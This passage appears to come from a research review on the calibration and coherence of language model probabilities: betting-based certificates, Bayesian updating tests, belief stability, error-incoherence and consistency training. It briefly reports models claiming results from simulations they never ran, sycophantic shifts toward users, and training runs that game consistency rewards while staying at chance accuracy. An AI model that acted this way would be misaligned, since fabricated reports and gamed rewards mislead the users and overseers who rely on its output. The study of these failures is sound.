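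Some inconsistencies between a system's answers prove nothing about its ordinary calibration. In Kato's example of a fair die, a system picks a face at random and gives it a probability of 0.83 when choosing among all six faces, but gives every face 1/6 when asked about them one at a time. The 0.83 is far too high for a fair die, but an examiner who sees only the answers can't rule out that the chosen face comes up 83% of the time, so the provable marginal error is zero.

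### Why the exact bound jumps

The marginal bound can change abruptly when the answers barely change. In the first example, the credence in not-A is 0.5 whether the credence in A is 0 or 1. If it is instead slightly lower when the credence in A is 0, and higher by the same amount when the credence in A is 1, the gambler can tell the two cases apart by the price of a bet on not-A and profit from both. The provable error then jumps from 0 to more than 0.25. If the two credences in not-A were 0.499 and 0.501, rounding them to two decimals would bring the provable error back to 0.

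To prevent such jumps, Kato limits how fast the gambler's stake can change with the price. If two prices differ by d, the stakes at those prices may differ by at most H × d, where the examiner chooses H. At prices of 0.499 and 0.501 with H = 5, the stakes may differ by at most 0.01, whereas a gambler without this limit would switch from buying a full ticket to selling one, a difference of 2. The guaranteed profit shrinks in the same proportion.

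| Shift ε | Exact bound | Stable bound, H = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

If the answers change by 0.01 on average, the stable bound changes by at most (1 + H) × 0.01, or 0.06 here. It is still a lower limit on the marginal calibration error, and for any positive H it is positive if and only if the exact bound is. But it can be far smaller than the exact bound, as in the second row. Kato proves that no bound that changes smoothly with the answers can always stay within a fixed factor of the exact one.

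### Seven positive certificates

Kato tested the stable bound on four systems that classify texts: Jev, the open-weight decision model Eikos-4B, its base model Qwen3.5-4B, and a version of the entailment model DeBERTa. The texts came from AG News, which has four topics, and DBpedia-14, which has 14 categories. For every text, each system chose among all the labels and also judged separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. On DBpedia-14, the systems also judged five combinations of labels.

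The gambler in this study is a program that learns its stakes from earlier texts and fixes them before it sees the answers for the next one. To test whether the calibration error exceeds some value, the program pays that value in each round and receives the guaranteed profit. If the error did not exceed that value, the program's capital would have at most a 1 in 140 chance of ever growing 140-fold. The certificate is the largest value at which the capital grew 140-fold. With seven certificates, the chance that any is too high is at most 7/140, or 5%.

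Kato preregistered the study, fixing the method and the number of texts before collecting the main data. All seven certificates were positive, and each first rose above zero after 170 to 1,580 texts.

| System | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not collected |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

Jev has no certificate for DBpedia-14 because it did not meet the preregistered condition in a pilot with 200 texts, where its bound was zero. A certificate of zero means only that calibration has not been refuted.

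A simpler gambler, whose stakes did not depend on the prices, could test only the mean level, but it finished within 0.009 of every certificate. So most of the miscalibration that the method proved on these texts was a bias in the average answers, which an examiner could have found by adding up averages. Kato also used the correct labels to estimate the calibration errors. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of these estimates, so a substantial part of the error could be detected from the answers alone.

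That proportion may not hold for other systems, since a perfectly coherent one would get a certificate of zero however large its error. The certificates also depend on the texts being independent draws from one source and on the examiner having described the logic correctly. If the examiner leaves out a possible label, even a coherent and calibrated system can get a positive certificate.

### Readouts that look coherent because they are always certain

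Matta and colleagues compared calibration and coherence using the three common readouts on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They measured calibration on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, sorting the answers into 20 groups by confidence and taking the weighted root-mean-square gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.251 for the shares of samples and at least 0.700 for the stated numbers and token probabilities. Sample shares were also much better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with less than 0.6 for the other two.

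Stated numbers seemed to do best on the coherence tests. They broke the rule for two-step questions much less often than sample shares did (4.9% against 31%). A stricter test used the product rule, under which confidence in the whole answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second given the first. The average gap was 0.257 for sample shares, 0.268 for token probabilities and 0.060 for stated numbers.

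Both figures are low because nearly all the stated numbers are close to 1. A model that outputs 0.99 for the whole question and for each step misses the product rule by only about 0.01 (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98), even if most of its answers are wrong. Matta and colleagues describe common readouts as apparently well calibrated, but in this test the readout that did best on the two-step rules was badly miscalibrated.

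The 31% may overstate the model's incoherence, because each share came from only 16 samples. Suppose a model is coherent, with a true share of 0.8 for both the whole question and the second step. If any excess counts as a violation, two batches of 16 samples will still produce a violation about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops in confidence were substantial, which noise explains less easily. In five other models, which they tested on fewer questions, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%.

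They also examined three changes that lowered the calibration error of sample shares.

| Change | Calibration error | Gap from the product rule | Difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences (Llama-3.1-70B) | 0.365 → 0.325 | 15% larger | not reported |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Llama-3-8B) | 0.271 → 0.212 | 0.244 → 0.144 | 0.498 → 0.488 |
| 16 samples instead of 4 (six models) | 0.436 → 0.339 | not reported | 0.438 → 0.508 |

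Training on human preferences also reduced the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498, so confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues conclude from such results that calibration is "orthogonal" to coherence and that common interventions leave structural violations unchanged. The second row does not fit that conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from the product rule by 41%, although it hardly changed the model's sensitivity to wording. Calibration and coherence can improve together, but improving one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

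### Why more coherent models are often more accurate

Andrews and Sarkar nevertheless found that the more coherent of their 15 models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Kato reports that Paleka and colleagues also found a correlation between the amount of arbitrage in a system's forecasts and its later Brier scores. These findings are compatible with the examples above, partly because the Brier score penalizes incoherence directly. Predd and colleagues proved that moving to the closest coherent credences lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. For Mistral Small 3.2, with its mean arbitrage profit of about 0.2, this move would typically lower the total over the 14 events by at least 0.2² = 0.04, or about 0.003 per event. Even this minimum is noticeable, because the mean Brier scores of all 15 models spanned only 0.019.

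A better Brier score does not imply better calibration. In Kato's first example, the credences in A and not-A are 0 and 0.5 when A is false, and 1 and 0.5 when A is true. The closest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.25 and 0.75 when A is false, and 0.75 and 0.25 when A is true. This correction halves the Brier penalty, from 0.25 to 0.125 per case. But A is now always false when its credence is 0.25 and always true when its credence is 0.75, so credences that were perfectly calibrated are off by 0.25, even though every certificate for the corrected system would be zero.

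A shared cause may explain much of the remaining correlation, because a model that is better at reasoning about stock returns is likely to forecast them better and to notice how the questions are related. The correlation can disappear with other measures and models. Matta and colleagues found that in the Llama 3 family, confidence varied more between wordings as models grew, from 0.28 with 3 billion parameters to 0.50 with 8 billion and 0.63 with 70 billion. The models' calibration errors were 0.36, 0.27 and 0.37, with no clear trend. The wording test covered only 35 facts.

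A correlation between models also does not show how to repair a particular answer. In the tests of *Latent Coherence*, replacing a model's direct probability with the average implied by its other answers would correct bad judgments in some models and introduce errors in others.

### When the shares of sampled meanings are calibrated

Sample shares always add up to 1 for a single question, but that does not make them calibrated. Calibration tests usually use the share of the most common meaning rather than the entropy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the probability that a specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, which is how widely belief is spread over all the answers. A share of 70% can be checked against a success rate of 70%, but no success rate corresponds to an entropy of 0.80 nats.

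In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common meaning was correct as often as its share of the answers implied. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all tests where they answered directly, in either a word or a sentence. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones.

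Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose that whenever a base model gives one meaning a probability of 70%, that meaning is correct only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average loss by the relative entropy between the two distributions, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats. Training should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. But a model writes one token at a time, so it can adjust the probability of a meaning only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have that meaning.

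This explanation implies that two common practices can destroy calibration:

- **Training for rewards.** Human preferences and other rewards replace the text-prediction loss, so nothing pushes the shares towards the success rates. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, a version trained to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences became significantly miscalibrated.
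- **Step-by-step reasoning.** A model that has to work out a solution can't predict its answer in advance. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share was much lower than 100%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly. They gave Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. The models that learned this task best were also the best calibrated. Researchers could use this task to judge where to expect calibration without needing labelled answers. Some steps of the theory remain unproved, and it applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions.

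The theory partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody has described a mechanism linking sample shares to credences. It describes a mechanism linking the shares to success rates, for base models at temperature 1. It doesn't settle whether the shares also equal the model's credences, since calibration only concerns averages over many questions.

The results are much worse for models that have had further training, which are the ones most people use. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and PopQA questions about obscure subjects. They sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten ranges of confidence. Each cell gives the error for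 sample shares, then the error for stated confidence.

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.79 | 0.31 / 0.46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.47 |

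Sample shares did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but their smallest error was still 0.17. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer 84% of the time on average but answered 48% of the questions correctly. The errors on Humanity's Last Exam are large partly because the models answered only 5% to 21% of its questions correctly, which left much room for overconfidence.

A small part of such errors can come from the measurement itself. An examiner who picks the most common answer and measures its share in the same samples will, on average, overestimate that answer's probability. If two answers are equally likely, the larger share in ten samples averages 0.62 instead of 0.5. For the figures in the table, Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. With 50 samples, this correction never changed the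 calibration error by more than 0.02, so these models really are overconfident.

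## Consistency while a system reasons, updates and acts

The measures so far compare a system's answers when its information stays the same. A system that passes them can still mishandle new evidence, for example by reading it as support for whatever it already thought. Consistency over time also requires that credences change by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, and that a forecaster not be able to predict the direction of its own next revision.

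### Bayes' rule and the martingale property

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of having an infection and orders a test. The test is positive for 80% of infected people and 20% of others, so the chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Infected people account for 0.24 of that 0.38, so by Bayes' rule the doctor's credence in infection should rise to 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63 after a positive result and fall to 0.06/0.62 ≈ 0.10 after a negative one. The doctor then repeats the test, whose errors are independent of the earlier ones.

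| Results so far | Chance of these results | Credence in infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 |
| One positive | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| One negative | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Two positive | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Two negative | 0.46 | 0.03 |

Each test is sure to change the credence, but the average over the possible results stays at 0.30. After one test the average is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30, and after two it is 0.22 × 0.87 + 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.03 = 0.30. Credences have the martingale property when the expected next value always equals the present one.

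A gambler can make a certain profit from a forecaster who violates it. If the doctor would move to 0.70 after a positive result and to 0.35 after a negative one, the gambler could buy a ticket on infection from the doctor today for 0.30 and sell it back tomorrow for at least 0.35.

Passing the test proves little by itself. If a doctor ignores every result and keeps the estimate at 0.30, those estimates also have the martingale property. Even a doctor who follows Bayes' rule perfectly may have started with an inaccurate estimate of 0.30.

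### How far models move when evidence arrives

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how models revised their beliefs with the revisions implied by their own probabilities. In one text, a speaker names a favourite novelist, with or without first mentioning a preference for "social observers". By Bayes' rule, this clue should multiply the odds of Jane Austen against William Shakespeare by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the model assigns to the clue if the speaker prefers Austen, divided by the probability it assigns if the speaker prefers Shakespeare.

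Suppose the likelihood ratio is 4, but the model's odds only go from 1:2 to 1:1. The log odds should have risen by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 but rose by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the model moved half as far as it should have.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual changes, calculated over 6,460 combinations of names, clues and contexts. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it rose steadily with size. But a correlation doesn't measure how far a model moves, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect 1. Every model in the study moved too little. In the ten models with detailed results, the actual change was typically between 30% and 48% of the expected one, and even the larger models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

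Fluri and colleagues earlier found no improvement in this kind of consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They measured the size of the errors, and Imran and colleagues suspect that this measure penalizes models for being confident. All the models in the newer study were base models, so it provides little evidence about the chatbots that people use.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested more recent models on longer runs of evidence. In its earlier Dutch-book tests, stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules of probability on 3 of 30 sets of forecasting questions, and Gemma-4-31B did so on one.

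The researchers then tested updating within a dialogue in two settings. In the game Twenty Questions, a model assigned probabilities to animals after each reply. The researchers worked out what Bayes' rule implied from the model's own estimates of how well each animal fitted each reply, so this tested only consistency. In ProteinWorld, they invented eight classes of protein and six experiments and told the model all the relevant probabilities, so there was one correct result.

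Models that had to answer without reasoning did badly in both. Their credences soon departed from the Bayesian ones, and by the end they gave the true answer at least 0.30 less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions and matched the Bayesian program in ProteinWorld.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula and required a simulation. Models set the problem up correctly, but some then reported the output of simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the Bayesian result. Much of the failure in simpler tests may therefore come from models having too little opportunity to calculate.

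The same comparison can reveal sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *BASIL* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to a model's stated prior and compares the result with the model's stated posterior. A user's opinion is often weak evidence, so a model that shifts towards it may be updating more than its own probabilities justify.

### Revisions that can be predicted

Most questions come without likelihoods, so an examiner can't calculate the correct revision. The martingale property still applies. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it on models that reason in writing. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it favoured a claim at each stage. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

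revision = slope × starting credence + constant

The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing revisions in credence on starting credences. Under the martingale property, it should be zero. Suppose starting credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The revisions are −0.1, 0 and +0.1, so the slope is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. High credences rise and low ones fall, a pattern called belief entrenchment.

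The experiments tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These are slopes for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Instructions to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

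Setups with scores further from zero also produced worse forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than assigning every event a 50% chance, which results in a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers did not establish a similar link for the papers.

Random errors by the judging model can't explain the positive scores, because if the judge rates a starting credence too high, the revision looks too low, which pushes the slope down. More seriously, a positive slope can also come from good reasoning, since a model whose first credences are too cautious should raise the high ones and lower the low ones as it thinks. The score also leaves out the constant, so a model that raised every credence by 0.1 would score zero even though its revisions are predictable.

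Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, also removed the new arguments. They had Llama-3.1-8B write one answer after another to the same multiple-choice question and calculated the exact probability of each option at every step. The model's earlier answers can shift these probabilities without making it inconsistent, as long as the shifts cancel out on average. Suppose option A has a probability of 0.6 and option B has 0.4. If writing A raises A's probability to 0.7 and writing B lowers it to 0.45, the average is still 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60.

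On a common-sense question, the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers put five ordinary answers from the model into the prompt. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. An examiner who reads the first answer in such a list may get a different credence from one who reads the tenth.

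### Falling entropy during an interview

A system should usually become less uncertain as it gathers information. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a program that directs a language model through an interview, for instance with a patient. The language model lists the factors that could separate the possible diagnoses and labels their values likely, neutral or unlikely. The program turns these labels into numbers, picks the question that should reduce entropy the most, and uses Bayes' rule to update on the reply. Because the language model does none of the probability calculations, a smooth fall in entropy does not show whether it could update coherently by itself.

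With Qwen2.5-32B on a set of 140 clinical cases, the average entropy over the possible answers fell from about 1.4 nats, roughly that of four equally likely answers, to 0.82. The average probability of the leading answer rose from 0.35 to 0.66. Echarghaoui and colleagues do not equate this with reaching the right answer, and their other results support that caution. The program's leading answer was correct in 62.9% of the clinical cases, while the language model, which wrote the final answer after seeing the whole interview, was correct in 73.6%. On a set of detective cases, the program was correct in 63% and the language model in 47%. The program's probabilities were also overconfident on the clinical cases and underconfident on the detective ones, so the same entropy indicated different levels of accuracy in the two fields.

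The entropy also depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. By default, "likely" counts as 0.8 and "unlikely" as 0.2, so a factor with one likely and one unlikely value starts with an entropy of 0.50 nats. Changing the numbers to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers this starting entropy to 0.33 nats. In a test on the clinical cases, that change cut accuracy from 73.6% to 52.1%.

### Beliefs under challenge

Two beliefs with the same credence can differ in how easily they change. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that assigns equal credence to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also treats it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

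The researchers measure a belief's stability by taking each other statement the model does not reject and checking whether the model's credence in the belief, given that statement, stays above a threshold. The stability is the share of statements for which it does. If there are ten such statements, and the credence that Oslo is in Norway stays above the threshold for seven of them, that belief has a stability of 0.7. To estimate these conditional credences, the researchers trained classifiers on the model's internal states as it processed sentences that began with "Given" and then stated the condition. The threshold is the lowest probability among the statements that the classifier counts as believed.

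Across 12 models, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's credence explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When researchers repeatedly challenged the models' beliefs in conversation, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable ones with similar credences in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

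A misconception that fits everything else a model accepts would be very stable, so high stability isn't a sign of truth. Low stability can result from correct updating, since anyone who learned that Oslo was in Sweden should stop believing that it was in Norway. The fault in the example is that the model has not ruled out two incompatible statements.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model could keep to a secret choice. The model chose one of ten numbers or objects without revealing it, then answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked for the target in the copy, so that the question didn't affect the game.

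The target changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o switched numbers in 43% of turns and objects in 23%, yet the researchers found no contradictions among its answers, so the conversation alone would not have revealed the switches. The researchers had set GPT-4o's temperature to 0, so sampling noise did not cause them. Reasoning did not reliably reduce switching, and it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's rate for numbers from 38% to 54%.

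This may not be a change of belief, because a model that hasn't written down its choice may have none to remember. It may instead pick again at each probe from the candidates that still fit. This explanation is consistent with the targets holding steady when the researchers put the choice into the conversation. All the models tested dated from 2025 or earlier.

### Do stated probabilities predict choices?

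A credence matters most when something depends on it. Smolin and Wilder's experiments on kidney disease, Werewolf and social science allow a close comparison of words and choices. They assumed that a single number z lies behind all of a model's responses to a case, and that it affects each yes-or-no choice through the formula

log odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log odds of z.

The constants a and b describe how the model responds to one particular request. Together they determine the threshold, the value of z at which the model says yes half the time, and b determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. The two models in the table both have a threshold of one third.

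| Inferred belief z | Chance of "yes", b = 4 | Chance of "yes", b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Strong models behaved more like the middle column and weak ones more like the last. The inferred number explained about 60 to 90% of the variance in the strongest models' responses. It still predicted their choices well when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two subjects and tested it on the third.

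The researchers also described the same decision in three ways. A model might be told to say yes if the probability exceeded one third, told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points or lost one. A person who only maximizes the expected result would use a threshold of one third each time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, came closest to doing so. Weaker models changed their thresholds with the description and often required a higher probability before betting. Risk aversion could justify the higher threshold for bets, so not every such difference is an error.

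As noted earlier, a single stated probability predicted the best models' other responses almost as well as the inferred number. Such a model may still act on credences that break the rules of probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* treats agreement between responses and obedience to the rules of probability as separate questions. It also tests whether stated beliefs obey the law of iterated expectation, which requires a credence to equal the average of the credences the model would hold after learning more.

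Even a strong link between what a model says and what it chooses may hold only within one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Choices were also generally easier to predict from a probability given after the same reasoning than from one given after different reasoning.

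### Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

Self-consistency, a common method that samples several lines of reasoning and picks the most frequent answer, compares only the final answers, so attempts can count as agreeing even when their reasoning differs or is invalid. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs are in a box with three rows of four. One attempt multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 12, while another adds 3 and 4, then adds an unexplained 5. The method treats these attempts as in full agreement because both answers are 12.

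A reasoning graph shows the steps in a system's reasoning as nodes and the support between them as links. *GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) scores such graphs for whether the steps fit together in meaning and in cause and effect, and treats a low score as high uncertainty. The paper compares this uncertainty with faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning really leads to the answer. Uncertainty rose as faithfulness fell in 88.9% of the configurations tested. The measure outperformed existing ones in 77.8% of comparisons and was 32.5 times faster on average.

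Revalor and colleagues also use the score to choose between answers. When they removed the lines of reasoning this method had selected, faithfulness fell in 31% of answers on average, and in up to 55% in some settings. Checking the links can reveal a right answer that rests on a bad argument, but not a false premise from which the rest follows logically.

### Incoherence as a share of error

The word "incoherence" acquired another meaning in 2026, when Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

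error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Their main results use a version based on relative entropy, but the version based on squared errors is easier to follow. Suppose a statement is true, so the ideal credence is 1, and each model gives its two credences equally often.

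| Credences given | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 or 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The worst model gets the best score and the most accurate model gets the worst score, because the measure describes only what the error consists of. Unlike the other measures of consistency, it also requires a correct answer for every question, although the variance alone can be calculated without one.

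The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 samples each. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. Such questions tend to be harder, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in attempts of above-median length than in shorter ones, though accuracy was similar.

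This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the scatter, because a model may write more when its answers would vary anyway. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it more predictably. Averaging four answers from the model in the second row of the table would cut its variance from 0.09 to 0.0225 and its error-incoherence from 0.26 to 0.08, without changing its bias.

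Model size had mixed effects. Variance made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' error on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the increase noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. They conclude that the failures of advanced systems on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

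The online critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", while the experiments measure something else. By the paper's definition, a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question are both perfectly coherent. A system whose errors are tiny but random is highly incoherent, but could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. The critique also argues that most of the experiments show incoherence staying level or falling as models grow. It adds that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence about capable systems with the wrong goal.

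The objection to the name is sound. A model that always gives a credence of 0.99 to both a statement and its negation breaks the rules of probability, but its answers have no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero. A co-author replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" but keeps the conclusion about industrial accidents.

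## What happens when a system is trained to be coherent

A developer who can measure inconsistency without correct answers can also train a model to reduce it. This training needs no labeled answers because the model supplies its own training signal, and it has raised accuracy in several experiments. However, some runs have produced models that are almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

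### Three training objectives

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning. A program samples answers from a model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from an answer key, but label-free training replaces the key with a measure of consistency.

**Lower entropy.** The simplest reward is minus the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes an answer of T tokens:

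reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

One version groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, each answer in the first group gets a reward of 0.7, each in the second gets 0.2, and the one in the third gets 0.1.

**Agreement.** In majority voting, an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer among the samples and 0 otherwise. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general objective that also covers answers to different but related questions:

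maximize L + λ × average of φ

Here L is an ordinary training objective, such as accuracy on labelled examples. For each pair of answers, φ is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If a fifth of the pairs conflict and λ is 0.5, the average penalty is 0.1.

**Betting losses.** The developer adds the profit that a gambler could guarantee against the model's credences:

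minimize task loss + λ × guaranteed profit

Credences of 0.6 in both a statement and its negation give a profit of 0.1. Changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 removes the penalty, but so does changing them to 0.4 and 0.6.

### The case in favour

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why training a model to be coherent could make it more accurate. The paper defines coherence as how well a model's answers to different questions predict one another, and measures it by the probability of the whole set of answers. This is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

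The most probable set of answers does not always contain the most probable answer to each question. In their example, someone is more likely to use mustard than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.30), and more likely to use ketchup than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the probability of mayonnaise on both is 0.30, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

A more probable set of answers has a shorter description in an efficient code. Maximizing coherence therefore acts as a regularizer, which penalizes complicated hypotheses and favours answers that follow a common pattern over unconnected guesses. Qiu and colleagues prove that, by a worst-case standard, the best source for these probabilities is the distribution closest to the one that generated the true answers. They propose the pretrained model as the best available approximation.

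The proof covers a method that maximizes coherence while also fitting some labelled answers. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that maximizing coherence alone can achieve the same result. The theory also does not guarantee that training avoids a misconception to which the pretrained model assigns high probability.

One test of the idea used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model repeatedly answered 100 problems with some of its own earlier answers in the prompt, and its weights did not change. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% for it on GSM8K under different conditions, so the procedure may mainly have brought out ability that the initial prompt did not.

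In another test, GPT-5 was told to write both honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it assessed them one at a time, but a score for how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other was higher for the honest ones. Lies that a model tells without being instructed to may be harder to detect.

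Pres and colleagues argue that ordinary training can miss a model that changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, because it scores each answer separately. They add that recognizing a conflict between two answers is often easier than writing consistent ones. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the experiment.

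### Perfect scores without knowledge

A system that answers "7" to every question has zero entropy and always earns the full majority-vote reward. If 3 of 100 questions have the answer 7, its accuracy is 3%.

This system would fail a betting test if it also gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. But a system can pass both tests by assigning probability 1 to a single possible world. Suppose it is certain that tomorrow will be warm and rainy, so it assigns probability 1 to "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". If tomorrow is warm and rainy, every ticket pays exactly its price, so no combination of bets can guarantee a profit.

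The table compares this system with the incoherent credences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 from the earlier weather example, which allow a guaranteed profit of 0.033. Each penalty is the sum of the squared errors.

| Actual weather | Penalty for credences 1, 1, 1 | Penalty for credences 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0 | 0.89 |
| Warm and dry | 2 | 0.49 |
| Cold and rainy | 2 | 0.69 |
| Cold and dry | 3 | 0.89 |

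The incoherent system has the lower penalty in three of the four worlds. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

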